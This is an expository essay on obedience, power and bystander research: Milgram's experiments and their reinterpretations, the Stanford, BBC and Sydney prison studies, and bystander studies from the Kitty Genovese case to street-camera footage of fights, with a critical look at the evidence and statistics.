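Drawing on archival work by several researchers, Russell describes how far the experimenter strayed from the script, repeating prods, using them out of order and inventing new ones. Once he left the room and pretended to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on. In the early versions he stopped after the fourth prod, but in the version with women, near the end of the programme, he told one participant 26 times to continue. Women obeyed at the same rate as men in the heart-trouble version, 65%, but they may have been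 under more pressure.

Milgram noticed another reason why a polite phrase might be enough. To stop, participants had to defy the experimenter to his face, and he wrote that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison in which an average of 11% went to the end in versions where they could stop without directly confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% where they could not. Fear of confrontation may not account for the whole gap, since the versions differed in other ways too, but it would explain why so many people who wanted to stop waited for permission.

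### Followers of a cause

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think participants were more active than Milgram allowed. According to their theory of *engaged followership*, people harm others on instruction because they identify with a leader or a cause and want it to succeed. In Milgram's experiments, the cause was science. Historical research suggests that people who serve tyrants identify with their leaders and use initiative on their behalf, and *Working Toward the Experimenter*, by Reicher, Haslam and Smith, applies this idea to Milgram's laboratory. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, points out that participants stayed sensitive to the learner's plight while they shocked him, as people might when doing something unpleasant for a good purpose.

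Supporters of the theory point to what participants wrote later. Macquarie University's *Psychologists say Milgram’s famous experiment on obedience to authority has been misunderstood* describes feedback from 659 of the roughly 800 volunteers, most of whom said they were very happy to have taken part. But they gave this feedback after learning that nobody had been hurt, when it was comforting to think of what they had done as serving science.

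What participants said on the day was different. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 secretly recorded interviews from immediately after the sessions, 46 of them with people who had gone to the end. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, gives the reasons these 46 offered, often more than one each:

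| Reason given at least once | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|
| The learner was not really being harmed | 72% |
| They were following instructions | just under 60% |
| The experiment was important | under 25% |
| They had taken the money and owed their time | about 10% |

Only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". This is some evidence against the theory that participants went on giving shocks because they were committed to science, though people don't always name their real motives.

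Other evidence for Reicher and Haslam's view comes from a study in which people read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimated how much a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski object that for the heart-trouble version, which had one of the highest obedience rates, expert raters expected participants to identify more with the learner. This is less damaging than they suggest, because a correlation across some twenty versions can hold even if one doesn't fit. The study's bigger weakness is that it relies on guesses about how strangers felt in 1961.

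A more direct test of the theory is to change the experiment's purpose. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment that presented the memory task as a commercial marketing study, and participants obeyed as much as when it was presented as science. Participants in the French game show also obeyed at the same rate as Milgram's, though the show had no scientific purpose. A defender could say that people identified with the company or the television host. But if people will identify with any project they happen to join, the theory loses its most interesting claim, that they choose whom to follow.

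### Whether they believed in the shocks

If 72% of obedient participants thought the learner was safe, perhaps they did nothing very wrong. Orne and Holland argued in 1968 that participants would have sensed that Yale would never let a volunteer come to serious harm, whatever noises came from the next room. One obedient man told the staff afterwards that "you're not going to cause yourselves trouble" by really injuring somebody. Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants had later said the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real.

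Milgram did not publish his assistant Taketo Murata's analysis of how participants' belief related to their behaviour. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) returned to it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that they used 656 questionnaires in which participants rated how far they had believed the learner was in pain. Of these participants, 56% had refused at some point, and those who believed in the pain were two and a half times as likely to refuse as those who doubted it. Gina Perry, the historian who led the work, concludes that many people stopped to spare the learner, and that the usual story of slavish obedience is wrong.

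Participants who believed the shocks were real were probably more likely to refuse, but hindsight may have exaggerated the link. Those who had gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to remember doubting the shocks, and those who had walked out had a reason to remember being sure. The interviews have the same weakness, and the interviewer was the actor who had just been giving the orders.

In any case, disbelief can't explain all the obedience. If Milgram's 80.1% and Perry's figures describe the same people, 44% went to the end and only about 20% thought the shocks probably weren't real or couldn't decide. Even if all those doubters obeyed, at least 24 in every 100 participants went to the end thinking the shocks were real or probably real, though some of them will have had doubts too.

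Russell and a colleague, Gregory, argue that doubting the shocks was no excuse for continuing. Because of the wall, nobody could be certain the shocks were fake, so anyone who carried on was risking another person's safety. Some participants reasoned this way. One who suspected a trick stopped because he "was not going to take a chance", and another, whose friend was the learner, said he didn't believe in the shocks but still refused to go on. The argument is persuasive as ethics, but it makes the finding milder, because taking a risk out of trust in a university is wrong but much less serious than knowingly torturing a stranger.

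Participants could have sweated and trembled even if they were sure of a hoax, so these reactions are weaker evidence than they seem that people believed the shocks were real. Grzyb and Dolinski cite virtual reality versions of the experiment in which participants show considerable stress even though the learner is a computer-generated figure.

### The rules that obedient participants broke

In 2026, Kaposi and his colleague David Sumeghy published a study of details that earlier researchers had ignored in 136 complete recordings from four versions close to the standard one. As Petrova describes it, they checked whether participants followed the rules of the supposed memory test. For each shock, the teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever someone skipped a step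 or did it in a way that made the test pointless.

Every fully obedient participant broke the routine at some point. They always pressed the switch, but on average 48.4% of their sequences contained at least one violation. Among participants who eventually refused, the average was 30.6% before they quit, and several of them followed the routine perfectly up to that point.

Violations were few while the learner was quiet, rose steeply as he began to protest, and stayed high after he fell silent, up to the last shock. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner could hardly have heard the question, so he was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock.

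Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific experiment had broken down and that what remained was unauthorized violence. The experimenter saw participants skipping steps and rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that he approved the violence by staying silent. They also see his silence as a form of coercion, because the stated rules no longer applied but participants still had to deliver the shocks. They accept that tapes can't reveal motives. Participants may have skipped steps out of anxiety or forgetfulness, or to get through the ordeal faster.

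The difference between 48.4% and 30.6% is also hard to interpret. Everyone who obeyed to the end went through the screaming and the silence, when violations were common, and many of those who quit never got that far. The obedient group would therefore have a higher average violation rate even if both groups behaved identically at each voltage. It is also easier to avoid any violations over 10 shocks than over 30.

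Even so, the result is hard to square with engaged followership, since someone who cared about the memory research would have wanted the learner to hear the questions. It fits disbelief better, because a person who thinks the test is a sham has no reason to be careful with it. It also fits a version of the agentic state in which people do only what the authority enforces, because the experimenter insisted on the switch and didn't enforce the rest. Coercion by silence can't by itself explain why some people stayed, because those who walked out had faced the same silent experimenter. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, says that the findings "aren’t a total overthrow of Milgram", which seems right, because Milgram defined obedience by the shocks, and obedient participants never left those out.

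### What each explanation implies in other settings

Under all of these accounts, many people kept pressing the switch while clearly unhappy about it. The accounts differ on what the same people would do in other situations.

If Milgram was right, people will carry out harmful instructions from any authority they accept, whatever its purpose, and recover their own judgement when it withdraws. Obedience fell when the experimenter left the room, which supports this, but Hofling's nurses set out to give a dangerous dose on a stranger's telephoned instructions. The nurses' behaviour is also hard to explain if most obedience comes from fear of a face-to-face clash. People with that fear should stop as soon as they can do so quietly, for instance by ignoring a written instruction.

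If participants went on because they shared the experimenter's aims, we would expect them to defy an authority whose aims they reject. We would also expect them to go on doing harm for a cause they believe in when nobody is watching. In any job without close supervision, that would make them more dangerous than people who see themselves as instruments of an authority, as Milgram thought participants did. If most participants doubted that the shocks were real, the same people would behave much better where the harm is certain and visible. They might behave no better where it is distant or uncertain, as when an official signs a form and never meets the person it affects.

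## Giving people power over others: the Stanford and BBC prison studies

Milgram tested whether people would harm a stranger when instructed to. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo wanted to see what people would do when given power over others. He and his students built a mock prison under Stanford University's psychology department and assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. They planned to run the study for up to two weeks but stopped on the sixth day, after sending half the prisoners home in distress. Textbooks came to present the study as proof that a powerful role is enough to make decent people cruel. That conclusion has lost support since 2018, when researchers who examined the study's archive described how much the staff had told the guards to do.

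### Six days in a basement

Haney, Banks and Zimbardo's *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* reports that 75 men answered an advertisement for male students to take part in a study of "prison life" for $15 a day. The researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature and had the least history of antisocial behaviour. Most were white and middle class, and they were strangers to each other at the start. The researchers randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Some men stayed on standby or dropped out, so the analysis covers 11 guards and 10 prisoners.

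Zimbardo made himself the prison's superintendent and appointed an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as warden. They met the guards the day before the prisoners arrived. According to Haney and colleagues, the guards were told little more than to keep reasonable order and not to hit anyone. They got khaki uniforms, whistles, wooden batons and mirrored sunglasses that hid their eyes.

On the Sunday, real police officers arrested the prisoners at home, then searched, handcuffed and fingerprinted them. At the mock prison, the staff stripped them, sprayed them as if for lice, dressed each in a numbered smock with no underwear, and put a chain around one ankle. The guards were to call them only by number.

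The first day was awkward, and film shows guards giggling as they gave orders. The prisoners rebelled on the second day. Zimbardo writes in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, his reply to later critics, that all nine guards came in to put it down, that one of them then called the prisoners "dangerous", and that several became much tougher afterwards. Roll calls had taken about ten minutes, but some now lasted for hours. Guards imposed repeated push-ups, limited food and used an unlit closet, two feet square, for solitary confinement. On the fifth night, one shift ordered prisoners to simulate sex with each other while the guards shouted and laughed.

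Four prisoners went home early because of crying, rage or acute anxiety, and a fifth because of a rash that the team attributed to stress. When Zimbardo called off the study on the sixth day, the remaining prisoners were delighted, and most of the guards seemed sorry it was ending. Two judges later scored 25 filmed incidents, in which guards made 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults. The judges saw one act of help, between two prisoners.

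In their first publication, the researchers described the guards' aggression as a "natural" result of wearing the uniform and using the power that went with the role. Zimbardo told *The New York Times* in 1971 that almost anyone could be made to behave brutally in a certain kind of situation.

### How the guards differed

Most of the guards did not become brutal. Haney and colleagues judged that at least a third had become far more aggressive than they would have predicted. Others were tough but kept to the rules, and a few were passive and rarely coerced anyone. A third of 11 guards is about four people, and the 95% confidence interval for four out of 11 runs from roughly 15% to 65%. That interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if each guard acted independently, but the guards worked in shifts of three and copied one another.

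The team had given everyone personality tests beforehand and concluded that dispositions explained an extremely small part of what happened. The study was far too small to support this. With 11 guards, a correlation between a test score and cruelty would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and personality scores very rarely predict behaviour that well. The one strong link the team found suggests that character did matter. Prisoners who scored higher on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes tended to stay in the study longer, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though this may be a fluke because the team tried many scales on ten people.

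The advertisement may also have attracted unusual people. In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one without the words "of prison life". Men who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and social dominance. Their presence could explain why several guards enjoyed the work, but not why guards behaved differently from prisoners, because random assignment would have spread such men evenly between the two groups.

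### What the archive contained

Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, began looking into the study in 2014 because he wanted to make a documentary about it. He went through the papers and tapes that Zimbardo had deposited at Stanford, interviewed about half of the participants by telephone, and published a book in French in 2018 whose title means *History of a Lie*. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, draw on his findings about the guards. (This Haslam is Alexander, who with Reicher proposed the theory of engaged followership.)

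The guards' instructions went well beyond keeping order. Zimbardo told them at the briefing that they could create boredom, "a sense of fear to some degree" and a feeling that the prisoners' lives were totally under the guards' control. Jaffe, the warden, then spent five or six hours with them. He advised them to give orders, never requests, in a firm voice like a policeman's. When one guard said he was worried about sadism, Jaffe replied that the university health centre was close by. The advice continued during the study. One guard wrote afterwards that Zimbardo or the warden had told the guards to be hard on Wednesday because they had been lenient on Tuesday. Another praised the warden's "very good sado-creative ideas", such as blowing whistles outside the cells at night.

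Jaffe and two classmates had run their own mock prison in a student dormitory that spring, as coursework for Zimbardo. Of the 17 rules in the Stanford study, 11 were copied from Jaffe's and most of the other six were adapted from them. Many of the punishments came from the same project, although Zimbardo had always said that the guards made up the prison's rules and routines.

The guards also knew what the researchers hoped to find. The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018) quotes Zimbardo telling them at the briefing that his grant was for studying "mob behavior, violence, loss of identity". Some guards saw themselves as assistants helping the scientists study the prisoners. Van Bavel, Haslam and Reicher report in Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* that the psychologist Jared Bartels showed the text of the briefing to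 new participants nearly fifty years later. The participants expected Zimbardo to be hostile to the prisoners and assumed he expected the same of them.

The Stanford guards who stayed may have been the harsher ones. One man dropped out after the orientation meeting because he foresaw "too much harassment". Another, James Peterson, says the staff told him after his shift that he need not come back. He had been fooling around, ordering prisoners to recite their numbers in a form of computer arithmetic. Zimbardo didn't remember Peterson, but told The Stanford Daily that the only reason to let a guard go was "if he was not playing his role". Dismissing guards for that reason would be a serious flaw in a study meant to discover whether people take on their roles.

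Some participants say they were acting. Douglas Korpi, the prisoner with the most famous breakdown, later said he had faked it so he could leave and study for an exam. He had told researchers something similar in 1971, though he added that "even while I was being upset, I was manipulating and I was being upset". Prisoners had a reason to fake distress, because the staff told some who asked to leave that they couldn't. David Eshelman, the guard prisoners nicknamed John Wayne, put on a Texas accent and modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*.

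The data are also thin. The team filmed about 12 of the study's more than 120 hours, concentrating on dramatic moments. Haney and colleagues admitted this in 1973, along with having become too involved to be objective. The counts of threats and insults therefore describe the worst scenes, and nobody can say how common such scenes were.

### The warden and the reluctant guard

An 18-minute tape records a conversation in which the staff tried to change the behaviour of a guard named John Mark. Jaffe had noticed that Mark was holding back, and called him in. "Every guard is going to be what we call a tough guard," he said. Mark answered that he wasn't too tough, and that if it were up to him he would let things cool off. Jaffe told him that the experiment would fall apart if the guards did, and that its results might lead to serious prison reform, which he was sure Mark wanted too. When Jaffe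 asked him to act like a stereotypical guard, Mark objected that he had met plenty of policemen and they weren't all alike.

Haslam and colleagues counted 57 uses of "we", "us" and "our" in the conversation, about one every 30 words. They see the meeting as an example of *identity leadership*, in which a leader persuades followers that they belong to the same group, that its cause is noble, and that harsh acts are necessary to advance it. This account fits the tape very well. It describes engaged followership from the leader's side.

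But Mark never became tough, so the tape is evidence that the staff tried to produce cruelty, not that they succeeded. Haslam and colleagues accept this. They write that with so few guards and no controls, nobody can rule out that the cruel guards would have been cruel anyway.

### What Zimbardo's defence meets

Zimbardo replied to the critics on the study's website in 2018 and, with Haney, in the journal *American Psychologist* in 2020. His reply is strongest on the charge that the staff ordered brutality. He banned physical force, and no document shows the staff telling guards to stage sexual humiliation. In the British Psychological Society's *Newly analysed recording challenges Zimbardo's account of his infamous prison experiment* (2018), Jarrett, who was persuaded by the tape, still noted that some guards went far beyond the script, for instance by making prisoners clean toilets with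 their hands. Zimbardo is also right that "acting" excuses little, since a prisoner ordered to do push-ups by a guard who is acting still has to do them. Eshelman's two colleagues on the night shift also joined in. Korpi has changed his story several times in 47 years, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Zimbardo adds that the pressure on Mark was mild compared with what real prison officers face from their superiors. That may be true, but he is conceding that there was pressure, and the published claim was that guards became aggressive without any. His statement that the staff gave no "formal or detailed instructions" is hard to reconcile with a briefing of five hours or more and with the rules Jaffe supplied.

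Zimbardo's most interesting argument is that, since some guards stayed kind throughout, the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative, and the researchers' expectations can't have dictated what happened. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the guards merely followed instructions, but it undermines his own theory at least as much. All the guards had the same uniform and powers, so if a uniform and a role make people cruel, the kind guards should have become cruel too. Something else must account for the difference, whether character, the company on a particular shift or Eshelman's example.

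Zimbardo has since retreated from his broadest claims. He calls the study a cautionary tale of what might happen to any of us, and he told *The Stanford Daily* that the early version was "overstated, and probably even from me". According to the newspaper, his long 2018 statement did not address all of Le Texier's specific points. Le Texier answered the 2020 reply in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020). The editors of *American Psychologist* rejected it, partly for adding too little and partly for its tone.

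### The argument over retraction

Le Texier and the journalist Ben Blum, who published a critical article in 2018, wanted textbooks to label the study a fraud or drop it. Zimbardo died in October 2024, and the sociologist Augustine Brannigan took up the question of retraction in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*. He thinks retraction would be desirable but is no longer possible, because the journal that printed the main paper in 1973 stopped publishing in 1978. The journal has a successor, which could presumably print a notice. Brannigan would settle for more responsible textbooks.

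Part of the case for retracting the Stanford paper is weaker than it looks. Haney and colleagues reported several tests of significance, including tests on the threats and insults, although Brannigan repeats Le Texier's complaint that the study had none. The tests are bad because they treat 61 insults as independent events, when a handful of guards on the same few shifts produced them. That is a reason to distrust the statistics, but any reader could have seen it in 1973. The abuse did happen, as even the harshest critics accept. The archive discredits the paper's explanation for it, and a correction attached to the paper would deal with that.

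*Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018), a joint letter from September 2018, had already eased the dispute. Zimbardo and Haney signed it with Reicher and Alexander Haslam, who had run a rival prison study. All four agreed that both studies were "one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments", and that they had no definitive evidence of fraud by any of the signatories. Several textbook authors told The Stanford Daily that they would keep the Stanford study but rewrite their accounts of it.

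### Guards without instructions

Reicher and Haslam ran their study with the BBC in December 2001, on a set built in a television studio. They chose 15 men and, after matching them on attitudes such as racism and authoritarianism, randomly made five of them guards and ten prisoners. The guards had better food and quarters, keys and the power to punish. The researchers gave questionnaires every day and took saliva samples to measure a stress hormone. At first the guards could promote a well-behaved prisoner to guard. The researchers then ended promotion to see whether prisoners would unite once they could no longer escape the group as individuals.

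The prisoners did unite, while the guards grew steadily less able to keep order. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'*, which Reicher and Haslam wrote with Van Bavel, reports that the researchers deliberately gave the guards no advice on how to behave. The guards disliked the role and couldn't agree on how to use their powers. On the sixth day some prisoners broke out and the regime collapsed. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune together, which soon ran into trouble because some members wouldn't work or obey its rules. A few men began planning to take over as new guards and run a much stricter prison. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day, two days early.

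Zimbardo dismisses the BBC study as reality television. He points out that every participant wore a microphone and knew that family and colleagues would watch, that the researchers intervened often, and that there were contests for promotion and private confessions to camera. His first point is a good one, because a man who expects to appear on national television as a guard may well prefer to look weak than to look like a bully. But some of the same men later planned a harsher regime on camera, so being filmed can't have suppressed every authoritarian impulse. His complaint about interventions also applies to Stanford, where he was both chief researcher and superintendent.

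The BBC study had five guards, so it can't establish how guards usually behave. But one counterexample is enough to show that the role by itself need not produce tyranny. The study's later days suggest a different danger, because cruelty nearly came from people who were tired of disorder and had found a leader who promised to end it.

### Three prisons in Sydney

The most useful but least famous of these studies is *The Effects of Three Experimental Prison Environments*, in which Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams deliberately varied what the Stanford study had left uncontrolled. In the 1970s they recruited 60 men aged 18 to 45 in the Sydney area, all screened for psychological stability and with ordinary full-time jobs. They included teachers, labourers, a barman and a policeman. The researchers randomly assigned the men to six groups, each with six prisoners and four officers. Each group spent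 four days in the same mock prison with the same daily timetable. The groups differed mainly in the officers' training, a two-hour session with a prison psychologist the evening before.

| Regime (two groups each) | What officers learned in training | What developed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard custodial | Keep prisoners secure and call them by number | Constant hostility, with harassment by officers and baiting by prisoners |
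| Individualized custodial | Keep prisoners secure but respect them and call them "Mr" | Formal and distant, with little open hostility |
| Participatory | Get to know prisoners and involve them in decisions about rules | Early suspicion, then cooperation, and some men called the prison their "commune" |

Both sides cite this result as support. Zimbardo does so because Lovibond and colleagues concluded that hostility came more from the way a prison is run than from the personalities of the people in it. Haslam and colleagues do so because only the strict instructions produced behavior like that at Stanford. The two readings are compatible, and together they refute the claim that roles alone are enough to produce such behavior. All 24 officers had the same job, the same power to put prisoners on report and the same building, but they behaved differently because their superiors had asked for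 different things.

The Sydney study had only two groups per regime, and one of the standard groups was much nastier than the other, which shows how much chance and personalities can affect a result. The staff also weren't neutral, since the superintendent twice told standard officers to ease up and stop reacting to provocation. Pressure from above therefore discouraged hostility at Sydney, while at Stanford it encouraged the guards to be hostile.

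One episode does suggest that a role can shape how people behave. Two officers were so fed up on the last night that the researchers took them aside, gave them beer, told them all about the study, and asked them only to go through the motions the next morning. When one of them was alone with the superintendent in a side room, the superintendent expected a wink, but the officer stood to attention and called him "Sir". He may simply have been keeping his promise to finish the job properly, but there was nobody in the room he needed to deceive.

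### Power in the laboratory

Mock prisons change many things at once. To test power separately, researchers have used simpler tasks, which produce much milder misconduct. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 students manage a small business whose workers, unknown to them, did not exist. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them. The other half had only the title of manager and their powers of persuasion. The workers' output was the same for every manager. Managers with real power interfered more, rated the work lower, credited their own control for the workers' efforts, and were less keen to meet them socially. Kipnis in effect measured contempt, which isn't abuse but might plausibly lead to it.

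In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders who decided how much real money they and their followers would earn. A leader could choose an option that benefited the group, or one that paid the leader more but cost the group more than the leader gained. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders with more followers or more discretion behaved more selfishly. The second, with 240 people, followed leaders over time and measured their personality and hormones. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

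The honesty result bears most on the question of character, because it suggests that a good test score under ordinary conditions predicts less about how a person behaves after some time in charge. It needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. Interactions with hormones often fail to replicate, and in the large replication project published in 2026, the typical effect shrank by more than half. Taking extra money from strangers in a game is also very different from tormenting a prisoner.

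On this evidence, power makes people somewhat more selfish and more dismissive of those beneath them. Serious cruelty seems to need more, such as a superior who wants it or a few people who enjoy it. The kinder guards' failure to stop the cruelty is almost as troubling. Zimbardo writes that none of them ever intervened. John Mark, who had stood up to the warden for 18 minutes, recalled decades later that he had not felt in a position to challenge the cruel guards, because he knew the experimenters wanted toughness.

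## Whether bystanders help: experiments and street-camera footage

Seven years before the kinder Stanford guards failed to step in, a murder in New York led psychologists to study people who stand by while a stranger suffers. The newspaper story about the murder that prompted their research turned out to be largely wrong. The research has held up better, although footage of real fights now suggests that victims get help much more often than the story led people to expect.

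### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley sexually assaulted and killed Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens. Two weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that 38 respectable citizens had watched him stalk and stab her in three attacks over more than half an hour, and that nobody had called the police during the attacks.

In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) checked the popular account of the murder against the trial transcripts and the work of Joseph De May, a local historian and lawyer. Moseley attacked twice, not three times. Of the five neighbours who testified, three had seen him and Genovese together, and none reported seeing the stabbing. One shouted and frightened him off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of their sight, and Moseley found her again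 in a stairwell that only one known witness could see into. Another neighbour, Sophie Farrar, called the police and ran to Genovese's side, and Genovese was still alive when the police arrived.

Some of the neighbours were at fault. An assistant district attorney on the case found only about half a dozen people who had seen what was going on, but he believed that many more had heard the screams. He kept two witnesses out of court because their conduct was so bad that it might have distracted the jury. Some residents say that people called the police after the first attack, but these accounts surfaced decades later. All ten popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined told the story of the 38 witnesses. Manning and colleagues add that the experiments the story inspired don't depend on its being true.

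### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested that the number of witnesses was the problem, whereas commentators had blamed the callousness of city life. A neighbour who saw lights in other windows knew that other people were watching but couldn't tell what they were doing. Each neighbour could feel less responsible because others might act, expect a smaller share of the blame, and assume that somebody had already called for help. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the weakening of each person's sense of duty when several people could act.

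To test the idea, they invited students at New York University to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The experimenter said he would not be listening. The other voices were recordings. The first speaker mentioned with embarrassment that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask the others what they were doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening, and timed how long he or she took to leave the room and report the seizure.

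| Others the student believed were listening | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

These groups are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 58% to 96% for the students who thought they were alone and about 13% to 58% for those who thought four others were present. Still, the trend is steady and too large to explain by chance. All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it. Psychologists call this pattern, in which a person is less likely to help when others are present, the *bystander effect*.

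The students who stayed in their rooms seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to help. As in Milgram's laboratory, some people claimed afterwards to have doubted that the emergency was real, and 20 of 65 ticked a statement that it must be some sort of fake. Students also said that the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, but the results in the table contradict this.

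Personality scales, including measures of authoritarianism and social responsibility, didn't predict who helped. Of 16 personal characteristics, only the size of the student's home community was related to how quickly they helped (r = -0.26), and testing 16 characteristics will usually produce about one such result by chance. But this is weak evidence that character doesn't affect helping. With about 65 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a real correlation of 0.20.

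### From noticing to acting

Latané and Darley later described helping as a series of steps, summarised in EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility for acting, decide what to do, and do it. The presence of other people can hinder any of these steps.

In one experiment, researchers let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. According to a textbook page from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people working alone noticed it in about five seconds. In groups of three, more than 20 seconds passed before anyone did.

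In another experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman crying out. The Conversation reports that about 70% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 40% in pairs of strangers and only 7% of those sitting with an actor who ignored the noise. Two people shared responsibility in both kinds of pair, so diffusion of responsibility can't explain the drop from 40% to 7%. The most likely reason is that a calm companion makes a crash seem harmless. The presence of others may also affect how people judge violence. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which readers of written scenarios thought mild violence less serious when more passengers were present.

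Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants, covering research from the 1960s to 2010. Overall, people helped less when others were present (g = -0.35). If half of all people would help, that means roughly 59% help when alone and 41% in company. The pooling method assumes that all 105 results estimate one true effect, but the effect clearly varied with the situation, so -0.35 is best read as an average over different kinds of emergency.

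The presence of other bystanders made less difference when the situation looked dangerous, when the attacker was present, and when the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster, and that in some cases they welcome the others as physical support. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, a man turned violent towards a woman, and the effect of having company depended on his size. When he was slight, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone and 6% if somebody else was with them, according to the British Psychological Society. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. These results come from only one experiment.

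### Haste, and a coin in a phone booth

Circumstances besides the presence of others also affect whether people help. In December 1970, Darley and Batson tested students at Princeton Theological Seminary, people one might expect to help a stranger (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). Each student prepared a short talk, then walked to another building to record it. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man whom two religious officials have passed by, and the others on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

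On the way, every student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. Help included stopping to ask if he was all right or telling the researchers' assistant about him.

Among students who prepared a talk on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Popular accounts make much of the finding that this difference was not statistically significant. With only 40 students in the analysis, a gap of that size could easily be either chance or real, so the experiment was too small to show that thinking about helping has no effect.

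The effect of haste is clearer, but the reason for it is not. Lyons-Padilla, summarising the study for a Stanford University website, points out that people in a hurry have to choose between helping and their other goals, and that people with time to spare notice more. Late students were also keeping somebody waiting, which gave them a reason to hurry, though a weak one when a man might be seriously ill. Answers to the questionnaires on religious attitudes didn't predict who would help, but they were related to the kind of help people gave.

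In a 1972 study, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and a woman then dropped an armful of papers in front of each person who came out of the booth. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) reports that 88% of those who had found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of the others. Only 41 people took part. Isen and Levin thought the coin put people in a good mood, but it affected helping more than almost any change Milgram made affected obedience, which is a reason to suspect a fluke or a flaw.

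Attempts to repeat the finding have supported that suspicion. In a follow-up, *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, people who found a dime were more likely to post a stamped letter that somebody seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark (1976) repeated the lost-letter experiment in *Dimes and Helping* and found no such difference. Their result is direct evidence against the follow-up but only indirect evidence against the experiment with the dropped papers. Philosophers who doubt that people have stable characters have nevertheless often cited the phone-booth study, along with the seminarian study.

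### Fights on camera

None of these experiments could expose participants to real violence. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used street-camera recordings from the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, to see how people respond to it. The camera operators had instructions to record every conflict they saw, from animated disagreements to serious assaults. The team kept 219 of the 1,225 clips, each showing a conflict between at least two people that was clear enough to analyse and began before police or paramedics arrived.

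Trained assistants counted as a bystander everyone present except the two people who began the conflict. Intervening meant making calming gestures or touches, standing between the parties, pulling an aggressor away, or comforting or physically helping a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. The researchers found no reliable difference between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

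Someone was also more likely to intervene when more people were there. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). For a fight with a 90% chance of intervention, ten more bystanders would raise the chance to about 96%, and ten fewer would lower it to about 78%. However, busy places may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect whether people intervene.

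The rate of 90.9% is higher than earlier studies found. Two studies of police files put it at 11% and 74%, and observers in bars saw somebody try to calm between 26% and 40% of assaults. Philpot and colleagues argue that police files leave out many interventions and that observers miss many too. Their definition is also generous, because a single calming gesture counts as intervening. But the recordings have no sound, so the coders would have missed anybody who only shouted.

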